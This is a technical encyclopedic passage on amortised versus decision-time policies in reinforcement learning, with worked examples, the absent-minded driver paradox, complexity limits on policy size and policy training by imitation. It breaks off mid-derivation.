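# Amortised and precomputed policies in learned agents with limited computation

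## Decisions computed in advance and decisions computed on the spot

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation an agent can meet. The term is used in control theory and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its policy by trial and reward. A traditional chess program works out each move when the position arises, by examining many continuations. A program with a neural network already trained to map positions to moves can instead run the network once and play the move it outputs. Such a policy is *amortised* because it spreads the large amount of computation used in training over many decisions, each of which then takes little computation. Computing the best action for the present situation when it arises is called per-decision optimisation, direct optimisation or decision-time planning,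 among other names.

The distinction matters most when an agent can do little computation at the moment of acting. A walking robot needs new motor commands many times a second and carries a small processor, but its training can happen months earlier on far bigger machines. But a learned rule can be good on average and still wrong in a particular situation, and an agent that only runs the rule cannot detect the error. Many of the strongest systems combine a learned rule with some computation at the moment of acting.

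### A small decision problem

Take a robot that carries parcels round a building. (The robot and its numbers are invented.) Its *state*, meaning everything about its situation that bears on what happens next, is the charge of its battery, high or low. It has two *actions*, deliver and charge. Each action brings a *reward*, a number that measures how good the immediate result is:

- Delivering on a high battery earns 7, and afterwards the battery is high or low with equal probability.
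- Delivering on a low battery is a gamble. Half the time it earns 7 and the battery stays low; half the time the robot dies in a corridor, which costs 5, and someone carries it back to the charger, so that the next state is high.
- Charging earns nothing and makes the battery high.

Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount* γ between 0 and 1, and here γ = 0.8.

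A problem of this form is a *Markov decision process*. Alver and Precup (2024), in *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, define it in the usual way as a list (S, A, p, r, ρ, γ), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, p the probabilities of each next state, r the rewards, ρ the probabilities of each starting state, and γ the discount. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The agent tries to find a policy π with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

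The *value* V(s) of a state is that expected sum when the agent starts from s. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected sum when the agent takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. A star marks the values under the best possible policy, and these satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right],$$

where s′ is the next state. For the robot, suppose that the best plan is to deliver when the battery is high and charge when it is low. Then V(high) = 7 + 0.8 × (½V(high) + ½V(low)) and V(low) = 0.8 × V(high), which gives 25 and 20. Putting those back into the equation yields all four action values, and they confirm the guess:

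| | Deliver | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Battery high | 25 | 20 |
| Battery low | 19 | 20 |

In the bottom row, where the battery is low, a delivery earns an average of 1 immediately and charging earns 0, so a robot that considered only the next reward would wrongly choose to deliver.

### The same problem, solved once or solved every time

Per-decision optimisation means that when state s arises the agent computes

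$$a = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

Comparing four numbers takes almost no computation, but obtaining them can take a great deal. In a large board game, Q* for a single position depends on a tree of continuations too large for any computer to search completely. A robot arm's actions are continuous torques, so even an agent with a perfect formula for Q would have to search for the action that maximises it. An amortised agent instead fits a function π_θ, with adjustable parameters θ, during training, and then computes a = π_θ(s) when it needs to act.

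The same move works far outside control. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, sets it out for any family of optimisation problems

$$y^*(x) \in \arg\min_y f(y;x),$$

in which x is the context that distinguishes one problem from the next, y is the thing to choose, and f is the cost. An amortised method learns a map ŷ_θ(x) that approximates y*(x). For an agent, x is the state, y is the action and f is −Q, so that minimising cost is the same as maximising action value. Amos's full definition also includes a probability distribution p(x) over contexts, and this ingredient is easy to overlook. Per-decision optimisation has no need of one, since it deals with whichever x turns up. A learned map has to be good for some mixture of contexts, and whoever trains it chooses the mixture, deliberately or not.

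Amos separates *fully amortised* models, which never consult f again once training is over, from *semi-amortised* ones, which do. A semi-amortised controller might start from the network's proposed torque and then take K small steps downhill on the cost,

$$\hat{y}^{\,t} = \hat{y}^{\,t-1} - \alpha \nabla_y f(\hat{y}^{\,t-1};x),$$

with α the size of the step. Full amortisation tends to work best, in Amos's account, when the solution changes predictably with the context, the range of contexts is not too large and y has at most some hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

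To amortise a cost ordinarily means to spread it out. The word entered this field through variational inference, a statistical technique that replaces an intractable probability distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. Finding that member means solving a new optimisation problem for every data point. Around 2014, several groups began to train a network that maps a data point directly to the answer, and described the inference as amortised. Reinforcement learning researchers had already been doing the equivalent without using the word. Amos observes that they almost exclusively use a learned policy rather than solving the control problem afresh at each step. The exception is problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which a standard method solves so easily that there is little to amortise.

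### Designs between the two poles

The lookup table is at the amortised end. The parcel robot's table has two entries, "high: deliver" and "low: charge", and choosing an action takes one retrieval. Tables are exact but need a row for every state, which rules them out for camera images or Go positions. Agents use a policy network for these instead. It takes one evaluation per decision and gives an answer even for states that never came up in training, whether or not the answer is good.

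A value network leaves some of the computation until the agent acts. If the network approximates Q, the agent evaluates every available action and takes the one with the highest value. If it approximates V, the agent also needs a *model*, which predicts the next state and reward, so that it can compare r + γV(s′) across actions. With exact values, the robot on a low battery compares 1 + 0.8 × 22.5 = 19 for delivering with 0.8 × 25 = 20 for charging, and charges. The difference is small enough that if the network overstates the value of delivering by 6 per cent, the robot delivers instead. Making this mistake once loses 1. If the robot makes it whenever the battery is low, the values of the two states fall from 25 and 20 to 23 and 17, a loss of 3 in the low-battery state.

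Search computes even more of the decision on the spot. With a low battery and no value network, a robot that looks one step ahead calculates a value of 1 for delivering and 0 for charging, so it delivers. Looking two steps ahead, it calculates 4.2 for delivering and 5.6 for charging, so it correctly chooses to charge. In network-guided tree search, a policy network suggests which actions to examine and a value network estimates what lies beyond the last step examined, so the search can be both narrow and shallow. In *Model-Based RL*, a set of lecture slides that accompanies their textbook, Sutton and Barto compare the value function to intuition, the model to thinking, and the policy to reflex or habit.

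The main example of search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The program keeps a tree whose root is the present state and whose branches are actions, and it repeats one cycle until the search budget runs out. It starts at the root and moves down the tree, at each node taking the action with the highest sum of two terms: the average result of earlier simulations through that action, and a bonus that shrinks as the action is visited more often. In network-guided versions the bonus is typically proportional to π_θ(a|s)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)), where N counts visits, so the program tries actions with high probability under the policy network early. When it reaches a state that isn't in the tree, it adds the state as a node and estimates its value, either by playing to the end with a quick default policy or by running a value network. It then uses that estimate to update every average and visit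 count along the path. Simulations therefore concentrate on promising sequences of actions, while the program still checks the others occasionally. When the budget runs out, the agent takes the root action with the most visits, and it searches again at the next state.

### Planning that does not choose the present action

An agent can use a model entirely in advance, although people often equate having a model with planning on the spot. Alver and Precup distinguish two kinds of planning by what the computation produces. *Decision-time planning* unrolls the model from the current state and outputs one action for that state, so each new state requires a new computation. *Background planning* uses simulated experience to improve a value estimate across all states, and the agent only queries that estimate when it has to act. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in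 Reinforcement Learning*, writes that background planning does not immediately improve the agent's next decision.

The plainest instance is the one-step tabular Q-planning of Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*. Pick a state and an action at random, obtain a sample reward R and next state S′ from the model, and update

$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\left[ R + \gamma \max_a Q(S',a) - Q(S,A) \right].$$

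The robot's table starts at zero, with α = 0.5. A simulated delivery on a high battery earns 7 and leaves the battery low, so Q(high, deliver) rises to 3.5. A simulated charge from low then leads to the high state, which is now worth 3.5, so Q(low, charge) rises to 0.5 × 0.8 × 3.5 = 1.4. The value of charging now includes some of the benefit of a full battery, although the robot has not moved. If the procedure keeps sampling every state-action pair and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to the best values for that model.

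By this standard, a policy produced by background planning is amortised however much simulation went into it, because the classification depends on how much computation remains when the state arises. Whether a trained network also does something like planning while computing its output is a separate and harder question, and the answer bears on some claims about safety.

### When the training pays for itself

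Suppose training costs C_train, one planned decision costs c_plan and one run of the policy costs c_policy. Over N decisions the amortised agent spends C_train + N·c_policy and the planning agent spends N·c_plan. The totals meet at

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{plan}} - c_{\text{policy}}}.$$

The number of decisions needed to recover a policy's training time depends heavily on how much time the policy saves per decision. Suppose training takes 100 hours on one graphics processor, a planned decision takes 2 seconds on the same hardware, and running the policy takes 0.002 seconds. The policy breaks even after about 180,000 decisions. A single robot that decides once a minute reaches that point in 125 days, and a fleet of fifty sharing the network reaches it in two and a half days. If a better planner needs only 0.05 seconds per decision, break-even rises to 7.5 million decisions,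 or over fourteen years for the single robot, which would use less computation by planning unless it ran for longer than that.

Amos gives an example from variational inference of how much faster a trained network can be than solving each problem from scratch. On a batch of 1,024 problems arising from images of handwritten digits, the network took 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Amos reports a speed-up of 25,000 times, though the rounded timings give 20,000. However, these were many similar problems with smooth solutions, and an agent whose best action can change abruptly from one state to the next is not guaranteed a similar speed-up.

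The formula also holds only if both agents decide equally well. If the policy's decisions are worse by an average amount ℓ, expressed in the same units as computation, then ℓ must be subtracted from the denominator. In the first example, a loss worth one processor-second per decision doubles the break-even point to about 361,000 decisions, and with a loss of two seconds the policy never breaks even. When the training data come from the planner itself, collecting M planned decisions takes M·c_plan of computation before any fitting begins, so the policy cannot break even until it has made more than M decisions of its own. If the building changes and the network needs retraining, the count of decisions towards breaking even starts again from zero.

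This arithmetic does not apply when the planner is too slow for the task. A robot that must correct its balance within a few milliseconds cannot use a planner that takes two seconds.

### Where the two ways agree, and a driver for whom they do not

If an agent faces a known, finite Markov decision process and has unlimited computation, it earns the same expected reward whether its decisions are computed in advance or on the spot. Computing in advance means finding Q* for every state and storing the best action for each. A planner that starts from the current state and completes its calculation finds the same Q* for that state, because the Markov property makes the agent's earlier path irrelevant. The two methods can choose different actions only when those actions are tied for best, so the expected reward is the same.

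Decision-time and background planning can also perform equally well when the model is learned. Alver and Precup compare a simple decision-time method, which simulates continuations of each action from the current state, with Dyna-Q, a background method that combines real experience with Q-planning updates. Both methods store their estimates in tables and learn their models as they go. The agents end up with equal expected reward once each model is *value-equivalent*, meaning accurate enough that the model's best policy is also best in the real environment. Alver and Precup expect a difference with neural networks, because bad simulations from a half-trained model can do lasting damage to a value network that trains on them, whereas a decision-time planner uses its simulations once and discards them. Their illustrative experiments fit that expectation, with the decision-time method performing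 as well or better.

All of these differences come from computation or the quality of a model. The standard example of another kind is a puzzle from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). An agent has *perfect recall* if it never loses track of what it has observed and done. Piccione and Rubinstein note that for such agents, a plan is optimal exactly when it is *time consistent*, meaning that at no point during its execution does a different plan for the remainder look better. It therefore doesn't matter whether an agent with perfect recall decides in advance or on the spot.

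Now consider a man in a bar, planning his drive home. If he leaves the motorway at the first exit he ends up in a disastrous area, with payoff 0. The second exit takes him home, payoff 4. If he passes both he spends the night in a motel, payoff 1. He is absent-minded and knows it: at a junction he cannot tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one. His rule must therefore be the same at both. "Always exit" earns 0 and "always continue" earns 1. If instead he continues with probability p, independently each time, his expected payoff is

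$$p^2 \cdot 1 + p(1-p)\cdot 4 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even a fair coin, at 1.25, beats both of the fixed rules.

This already differs from the parcel robot, which never gains by randomising. When no state can recur unrecognised on the same path, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities the agent assigns at any one decision point, so always choosing the best action there is never worse than randomising. The driver applies the same rule twice on one journey, so its probabilities multiply and the expected payoff includes a squared term. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) generalises this to a strong equivalence between decisions of this kind and maximising polynomials over sets of probabilities.

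The puzzle begins when the driver reaches a junction and thinks again. Let α be his probability that this is the first one. If he now applies a new p for the rest of the trip, his expected payoff is

$$\alpha\,(4p - 3p^2) + (1-\alpha)\,(4 - 3p),$$

and the best p is (7α − 3)/(6α) whenever that is not negative. It matches the plan he made in the bar only if α = 1, that is, if he feels certain of being at the first junction. But under his plan he reaches the second junction two-thirds as often as the first, so a sensible α is 3/5, and for that α the formula recommends p = 1/3. A driver who followed it would have to revise α in turn. The only p that survives the loop is 4/9, an exit probability of 5/9, as Piccione and Rubinstein find. Seen from the bar that rule is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, against 1.33 for the original plan. The driver has learned nothing on the road and wants nothing new,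 and thinking again has made him worse off.

Not everyone accepts the calculation at the junction. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the planning and action stages differ, but that no inconsistency follows. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves describe one way to avoid the inconsistency, which is to assume that the driver's present choice settles only the present junction and that his behaviour at the other is fixed at p = 2/3. At α = 3/5, exiting is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5, so he has no reason to deviate from the plan. They find some appeal in both this assumption and its opposite, and do not think either is universally valid. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) classify the many replies.

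*The Absent-Minded Driver*, a LessWrong post that shares its title with the Aumann paper, gives a blunter answer: the driver should remember, or recompute, the plan that was best at the outset and carry it out. The post connects this to updateless decision theory, in which an agent evaluates whole mappings from inputs to actions without first updating on where it seems to be. A commenter explains that reasoning at the junction goes wrong even when α varies correctly with p, because the driver then maximises his average payoff per junction visited. A journey that passes both junctions counts twice although it yields only one payoff, and the answer comes out near 0.53. The post concedes a weakness in its own solution, which ignores the probability of being at the first junction although many people feel it ought to matter. The case against using that probability to choose a rule seems strong,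 since it depends on the rule being chosen. Piccione and Rubinstein leave the paradox open but agree that committing to the original plan is the right norm.

Artificial agents can easily face the driver's problem. A network without memory whose sensors return the same reading at two points on one route must give the same output, or the same probabilities, at both. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that it is clear what an AI agent, unlike a person, will and will not remember, so a designer can tell when the problem arises. The remedy is to let the policy randomise and to judge it by the total reward it earns when run from the start. The decision does not have to be made in advance. A planner at the junction also arrives at 2/3 if it searches over rules for the entire journey, and goes wrong only if it searches for the best action from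 its current position.

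## Checking whether a small policy can exist

An agent can only use an amortised policy that fits in its memory and runs in the time it has. Such a policy may not exist, which is a different obstacle from the difficulty of finding one through training. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) illustrates the difference with graph colouring. It can take an enormous search to give every point of a network one of three colours so that no two linked points match, but the finished colouring is only a list with one colour per point. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) gives a more extreme example. The question of whether a given program ever halts has a one-bit answer, but no algorithm can compute that bit for all programs. A proof that every good policy is large therefore rules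 out a short one, but a proof that planning is hard does not, because a short policy may still exist and someone may find it with luck or a very large training budget.

In the break-even calculation, a policy that is harder to find needs more computation during training, while a larger policy usually needs more computation for every decision, because a typical neural network uses most of its parameters each time it runs. A larger lookup table mainly needs more memory.

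### Storing every answer

If n yes-or-no variables describe the state, a table of best actions has 2ⁿ rows. For n = 40 that is about 1.1 trillion rows, and each additional variable doubles that number. The problem itself may still have a very short description. Liberatore's example has ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. One sentence specifies this problem completely, but a full table of its transition probabilities has 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ × 10 entries, which is more than ten million.

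Chess programs use exact tables for endgames. An endgame tablebase records, for every position with only a few pieces left, whether the side to move wins, draws or loses under perfect play, usually with some measure of how far off the result is. The program looks up each position it could move to and picks the best, so it needs no deeper search. Each added piece can stand on about sixty squares, so it makes the table for a given set of pieces roughly sixty times larger. Complete tables take up terabytes even when compressed, and they stop at seven pieces, kings included, while a game starts with 32.

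The same growth takes a different form in control engineering. In *model predictive control*, the controller calculates the best sequence of inputs for the next N steps, applies the first, and recalculates at the next step. When the dynamics and limits are linear and the cost is quadratic, the state space divides into flat-sided regions, and within each region the best first input is a linear function of the state plus a constant. *Explicit* model predictive control computes all the regions in advance, so the device only has to find the region containing the current state and apply its formula. Different regions correspond to different sets of limits that the plan reaches. For one motor with a maximum and a minimum torque, each planned input is at its maximum, at its minimum or in between, so there are up to 3ᴺ combinations, or 59,049 for N = 10 and about 3.5 billion for N = 20. Many combinations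 never occur in an optimal plan, so real controllers have fewer regions, but the growth still limits the method to small systems and short horizons.

Neither case shows that a small policy is impossible, because that would require ruling out every compact way of writing one. A large table may just be a poor way to write a simple rule. For example, the rule "always toss coin three" takes 1,024 rows as a table but only a few words as a program.

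### A game whose optimal policy is large

Liberatore represents policies as Boolean circuits, which are arrangements of AND, OR and NOT gates, and measures a circuit's size by its number of gates. If a computer can do a calculation in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, then for each input length a circuit of polynomial size can do it too. A limit on circuits therefore also applies to neural networks, decision trees and any other rule that is compact and quick to run. This holds whatever a network computes internally, even if it runs a search.

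The decision problems in question have n yes-or-no state variables, small circuits that compute the transition probabilities and rewards, and a moderate number of steps. Liberatore asks whether they always have an optimal policy whose circuit is at most polynomially larger than the problem's own description. The answer, under a standard assumption, is no, and the proof uses a betting game about logical formulas. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". It is *satisfiable* if some assignment of true and false to the n variables makes every clause true. The game runs as follows:

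1. The agent repeats an action that adds a random variable, or the negation of one, to a list. After 3m additions, where m = (2n)³, the list spells out a formula of m clauses.
2. The agent bets that the formula is satisfiable (action S) or that it is not (action U).
3. It takes n further actions, each of which sets one variable to true or false at random.
4. A bet on U pays 2 in every case. A bet on S pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the random assignment satisfies the formula, and 1 otherwise.

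Any other order of play earns nothing. If the formula is unsatisfiable, S pays 1 and U is better. If it is satisfiable, at least one of the 2ⁿ assignments works, and S earns on average at least

$$\frac{2^n-1}{2^n}\cdot 1 + \frac{1}{2^n}\cdot 2^{n+1} = 3 - \frac{1}{2^n},$$

which is 2.875 for three variables and always more than 2. An optimal policy therefore bets S on exactly the satisfiable formulas.

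Choosing the best action is therefore NP-hard. (NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and 3-SAT is among the hardest of them.) That alone would not make the policy large. The policy has to be large because the rules of the game depend only on n, while the formula appears in the state, so one policy must handle every formula on n variables. Its trainer can study the rules for as long as they like, but the particular formula arrives only when the agent has to act, as the particular problem does for every amortised agent.

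A polynomial-size optimal policy for each n would thus supply a polynomial-size circuit for 3-SAT at each n. NP would then lie inside P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when each input length may have its own circuit, however hard that circuit is to find. Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that this would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is a series of classes above NP, and each level adds another alternation of "there is" and "for every", as in "there is a move such that for every reply there is a move that wins". Most complexity theorists expect the hierarchy not to collapse, but nobody has proved this.

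Liberatore's theorem covers any data structure of polynomial size from which an agent can compute the best action in polynomial time. Letting the policy remember past states does not help, because the list in the present state already records everything that happened. The theorem implies that the policy's size outgrows every polynomial, but not that the policy has to be as large as the full table.

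The same paper gives a separate argument. Checking whether a given small policy earns more than some amount k requires adding up rewards over all possible histories, a counting task in the class PP. Deciding whether any policy, of any size, earns more than k is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If small optimal policies always existed, one could decide this by guessing a small policy and checking it. All of PSPACE would then reduce to guessing plus counting, which Liberatore also considers improbable. Both arguments rest on unproved assumptions. Liberatore shows that if P equals PSPACE, every problem of this kind has a small optimal policy that reads the history. An unconditional proof that some problem lacks one would therefore also prove that P and PSPACE differ, which has been an open problem for decades.

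### Policies that are only nearly optimal

An agent that can tolerate a small loss of expected reward can play the betting game with a much smaller policy. With three variables, the random stage produces 216 clauses. Any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all of them with probability (7/8)²¹⁶, about three in ten trillion. Almost every formula the agent meets is therefore unsatisfiable, and the optimal policy is large because of satisfiable formulas that practically never arise. A policy that always bets U loses less than a hundred-billionth of the optimal expected reward.

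Allender and colleagues, working independently of Liberatore, prove a result that this reply doesn't address. Their problems also have a simpler structure. They are *factored*, so each variable of the next state depends on only a few variables of the present one, and the reward is a linear function of the state. The construction turns an interactive proof into a decision problem. In an interactive proof, a verifier that has modest computing power and can flip coins questions a prover with unlimited computing power, which tries to convince the verifier that a statement is true. In the decision problem, the state is the full contents of the verifier's memory, the agent's actions are the bits of the prover's answers, and the agent earns a reward only if the verifier accepts. Every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof in which a good prover succeeds whenever the statement is true and every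 prover almost always fails when it is false.

If a small circuit played the prover and earned just 1 per cent of the optimal reward, the verifier would accept a true statement in at least 1 per cent of plays and would almost never accept a false one. Anyone could then test a statement by simulating a thousand plays and looking for a single acceptance, and would miss a true statement only about four times in 100,000. Small circuits could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE. If they cannot, then for any polynomial limit on size and any polynomial factor q, there are infinitely many of these factored problems in which no policy within the limit earns more than 1/q of the optimum. A stronger assumption extends the result to exponential factors.

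Allender and colleagues point out that, for some choices of the underlying problem, every small policy does very badly on a non-negligible fraction of the states. So amortisation fails for some problems with simple, local dynamics and a reward that depends on one variable, even if the designer would accept a small fraction of the achievable reward.

### Storing the model, the policy or the values

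A designer who cannot store the policy may be able to store the problem's model instead. Several papers compare how hard it is to write down a problem's model, its optimal policy and its optimal action values, and in most of their constructions the model is the simplest of the three.

The earliest of these, by Dong and colleagues (2020), has two actions and a state that is a number between 0 and 1. Each action moves the state according to a function with a constant number of straight pieces, but the optimal action values need exponentially many. Applying a simple function repeatedly can produce this growth. The map that sends x to 2x below one half and to 2 − 2x above it has two pieces, and applying it ten times gives a zigzag with 1,024. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, object that this is one very special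 family of problems. They also argue that the number of straight pieces is not a fundamental measure of complexity and does not extend to functions in general.

Zhu and colleagues instead measure complexity by the circuits needed to compute a function. The class AC⁰ contains the functions that polynomial-size circuits can compute with a constant number of layers, where each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. Their introductory example amounts to a row of n lights. Each action flips two of them, and the agent earns 1 whenever all are off. Both the dynamics and the reward are in AC⁰. Flipping two lights never changes whether the number of lit ones is even or odd, so a state's value is above zero exactly when that number is even. Computing the value therefore requires computing parity, which is not in AC⁰. They extend this result to a much broader family of problems. They also report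 that in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed robots, networks approximated the dynamics and rewards with consistently lower error than they did the optimal action values.

The lights example is weaker evidence against amortised policies than it may look. Parity is hard only for circuits with a fixed number of layers, and a chain of n − 1 small gates can compute it. The best policy is also very simple. It switches off any two lights that are on, and if an odd number are on it can do anything, since the agent can never earn a reward. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, likewise doubt that the separation is significant, and note that neither earlier paper considers policies. They construct families of problems that separate the model, the policy and the value function. One family encodes 3-SAT or any other NP-complete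 problem. Another encodes the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a given circuit on given inputs. This problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

| Family of problems | Model | Optimal policy | Optimal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, interval | Constant number of pieces | Not studied | Exponentially many pieces |
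| Zhu and colleagues, lights | AC⁰ | Not studied | Outside AC⁰ |
| Feng and Zhong, 3-SAT and NP | AC⁰ | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Feng and Zhong, circuit value and P | AC⁰ | AC⁰ | P-complete |

Feng and Zhong translate the classes into neural networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and limited numerical precision. Such networks can represent the AC⁰ entries in the table's last two rows, but none of the NP-complete or P-complete entries, again assuming that certain complexity classes differ. So in the circuit-value family, a shallow network can represent the optimal policy exactly but not the optimal value function.

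Liberatore's paper also shows that if each action has a short, computable list of possible outcomes, a small, exact value function always gives a small policy, because the agent can use the model to compare actions one step ahead, as the parcel robot did. But under a further assumption about complexity classes, some small policies have value functions too large to store. These results concern exact values, whereas an agent only needs values accurate enough to rank its actions. For example, adding 100 to every action value in a state doesn't change which action the agent chooses.

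### Keeping the model and computing on the spot

The 3-SAT family has a simple model but a complex policy, so it makes sense to store the model and plan with it. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) gives a planner whose time per decision does not depend on the number of states, even if that number is infinite. The planner needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state.

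The planner simulates each of the k actions C times from the current state. It repeats this from every state it reaches, down to depth H, where it assigns the last states a value of zero. It then works back up the tree using the equation for Q*, replacing the exact expectation with the average over the C sampled successors. The calculation uses only the average value of the next states, which a few samples can estimate well even though they reveal little about the full distribution. Depth H is enough if discounting makes later rewards negligible.

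With k actions, C samples of each action and a depth of H, the planner makes about (kC)ᴴ simulator calls per decision. With 2 actions, 10 samples and depth 6, each state leads to 20 others, and the tree has 20⁶ = 64 million leaves. Including the levels above the leaves, one decision takes about 67 million calls, or over a minute at a million calls a second. One more level raises the number of leaves to 1.28 billion. The settings for which Kearns and colleagues prove near-optimality are far larger. If there are two actions, rewards are at most 1, and the discount is 0.8, as for the parcel robot, no state is worth more than 5. To guarantee a policy within 0.5 of the best, their formulas require a depth of 31 and over a billion samples of each action at every node. That is too much computation to run, so the theorem is useful for showing what the amount of computation depends on, rather than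 for choosing settings in practice.

Kearns and colleagues observe that the planner is itself a policy that uses the simulator as a subroutine, so a compact simulator yields a compact near-optimal policy. This is consistent with the impossibility results, which exclude policies that are both small and fast. The planner is small, but its running time is exponential in the horizon, and Kearns and colleagues show that this is unavoidable without further assumptions about the problem.

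### Natural tasks

The impossibility theorems prove that certain families of problems exist. They concern growth as n increases, so they set no minimum size for the policy of a particular robot with 40 variables. The proofs also use hard problems constructed to contain arbitrary computations, which carrying parcels round a building probably doesn't involve. A network can play strong chess without search, although no one could store a table for the whole game.

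Some kinds of structure guarantee a small policy. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller, 2013) approximates the value function by a weighted sum of simple functions that each depend on only a few variables. Under reasonable restrictions, the policy that acts on those values fits in a compact *decision list*, a sequence of if-then rules in which the first one that applies decides the action. For example, suppose there are 40 binary variables and ten actions, and each action's advantage over doing nothing depends on just five of the variables. Five variables have 32 settings, so 320 rules cover every case, whereas a table would need 1.1 trillion rows. If the rules with a positive advantage are sorted from largest to smallest, followed by "otherwise do nothing", the first rule that applies gives the best action. The quality of the policy depends on the accuracy of the approximate values,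 and the paper also gives a method for bounding their error.

Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, give the most direct evidence on where short policies suffice. They use standard planning domains, such as Blocksworld, in which the agent restacks blocks into a required arrangement, and Sokoban, in which it pushes boxes to marked places in a maze. One policy must handle every task in a domain, so its length stays fixed while the tasks grow. Outside Sokoban and one other domain, no training task had more than 65 objects, while test tasks had up to 19,615.

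Each policy is a short program of rules. An ordinary rule must lead to the goal whichever of its permitted options the agent takes, so the agent never has to backtrack. A *choose* rule needs only one of its options to lead to the goal, and the agent tries them in turn, backtracking when one fails. If a run meets k choices with B options each, the agent may have to try Bᵏ sequences. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the policies and was asked to keep such choices few. It also proposed new tasks to expose faults in the policies, and separate programs checked that every policy terminates and solves its training tasks.

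The learned policies used "choose" rules in one of the ten domains of a 2023 planning competition (Sokoban) and in 10 of the 33 domains of the Autoscale collection: Agricola, Freecell, Mprime, Nomystery, Peg Solitaire, Snake, Sokoban, Termes, Tetris and Woodworking. The other 32 policies, for domains such as Blocksworld, Logistics, Rovers and Satellite, do not search. Levitron, in the last column, was the strongest of the three conventional planners in the comparison.

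| | Domains | Solved by learned policy | Solved by Levitron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, no search | 9 | 810 of 810 | 586 |
| Competition, with search | 1 | 40 of 90 | 44 |
| Autoscale, no search | 23 | 676 of 690 | 531 |
| Autoscale, with search | 10 | 183 of 300 | 237 |

This division largely follows complexity theory. A search-free policy of this type decides in polynomial time whether a task has a solution, so it cannot cover a domain where that question is NP-hard unless P = NP. The question is NP-complete for Freecell and Mprime, PSPACE-complete for Sokoban, and in P for the four search-free domains named above. Even policies with choose rules cannot cover Sokoban unless NP = PSPACE, since Drexler and colleagues prove that their policies produce only plans of polynomial length. The Autoscale policy for Sokoban has 182 rules, 50 of them choose rules, and solved 3 of 30 tasks, while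 Levitron solved 27. In Woodworking, the policy solved 30 tasks and Levitron solved 16.

Whether a small policy exists depends on the objective as well as the domain. Five rules solved every Blocksworld test task, but those rules only have to reach the goal. If the agent must use as few moves as possible, no general search-free policy exists for Blocksworld unless P = NP, according to earlier work cited by Drexler and colleagues. Someone who finds that no small policy fits a task may therefore be requiring a solution closer to optimal than the application needs.

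Drexler and colleagues prove that each policy solves its training tasks but not that it solves every task in its domain, and the search-free policy for the Grid domain failed 14 of 30 tests. A choose rule in a learned policy also doesn't prove that the domain requires search. When they removed the features that can relate more than two objects at once, the language model resorted to choose rules in Tidybot, Rovers, Data-network and TPP, although all four are tractable. A designer whose policy seems to need search should check whether its inputs omit a useful relation before concluding that the task is too hard to amortise.

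## Training the policy

Even when a small enough policy exists, training still has to find it. Training methods differ mainly in how they score the network's output. A *regression* loss measures how far the output is from an answer that a slower method has already computed. An *objective-based* loss, in Amos's terms, scores the output by the quantity the designer cares about, which for an agent is reward. Some of the strongest game-playing programs combine the two in a loop.

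### Copying a teacher

The teacher can be a planner, a larger network or a person. If y*(x) is its answer in context x, the usual regression loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\,\lVert \hat{y}_\theta(x) - y^*(x)\rVert^2 .$$

Training a policy this way on a teacher's actions is *behavioural cloning*. *Distillation* often means that the student copies the teacher's full set of action probabilities π_T, and its usual loss is the cross-entropy

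$$-\sum_a \pi_T(a|s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a|s),$$

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Both methods need only pairs of states and answers. They never evaluate the reward, which helps when the reward is expensive to compute or nobody has written it down. But every pair costs one run of the teacher.

Cloning with squared error fails when a state has several good answers. Suppose a robot meets a pillar directly ahead. Steering −1 takes it safely past on the left, +1 takes it safely past on the right, and the teacher does each half the time. If the network outputs y, its expected loss is

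$$\tfrac12 (y+1)^2 + \tfrac12 (y-1)^2 = y^2 + 1 .$$

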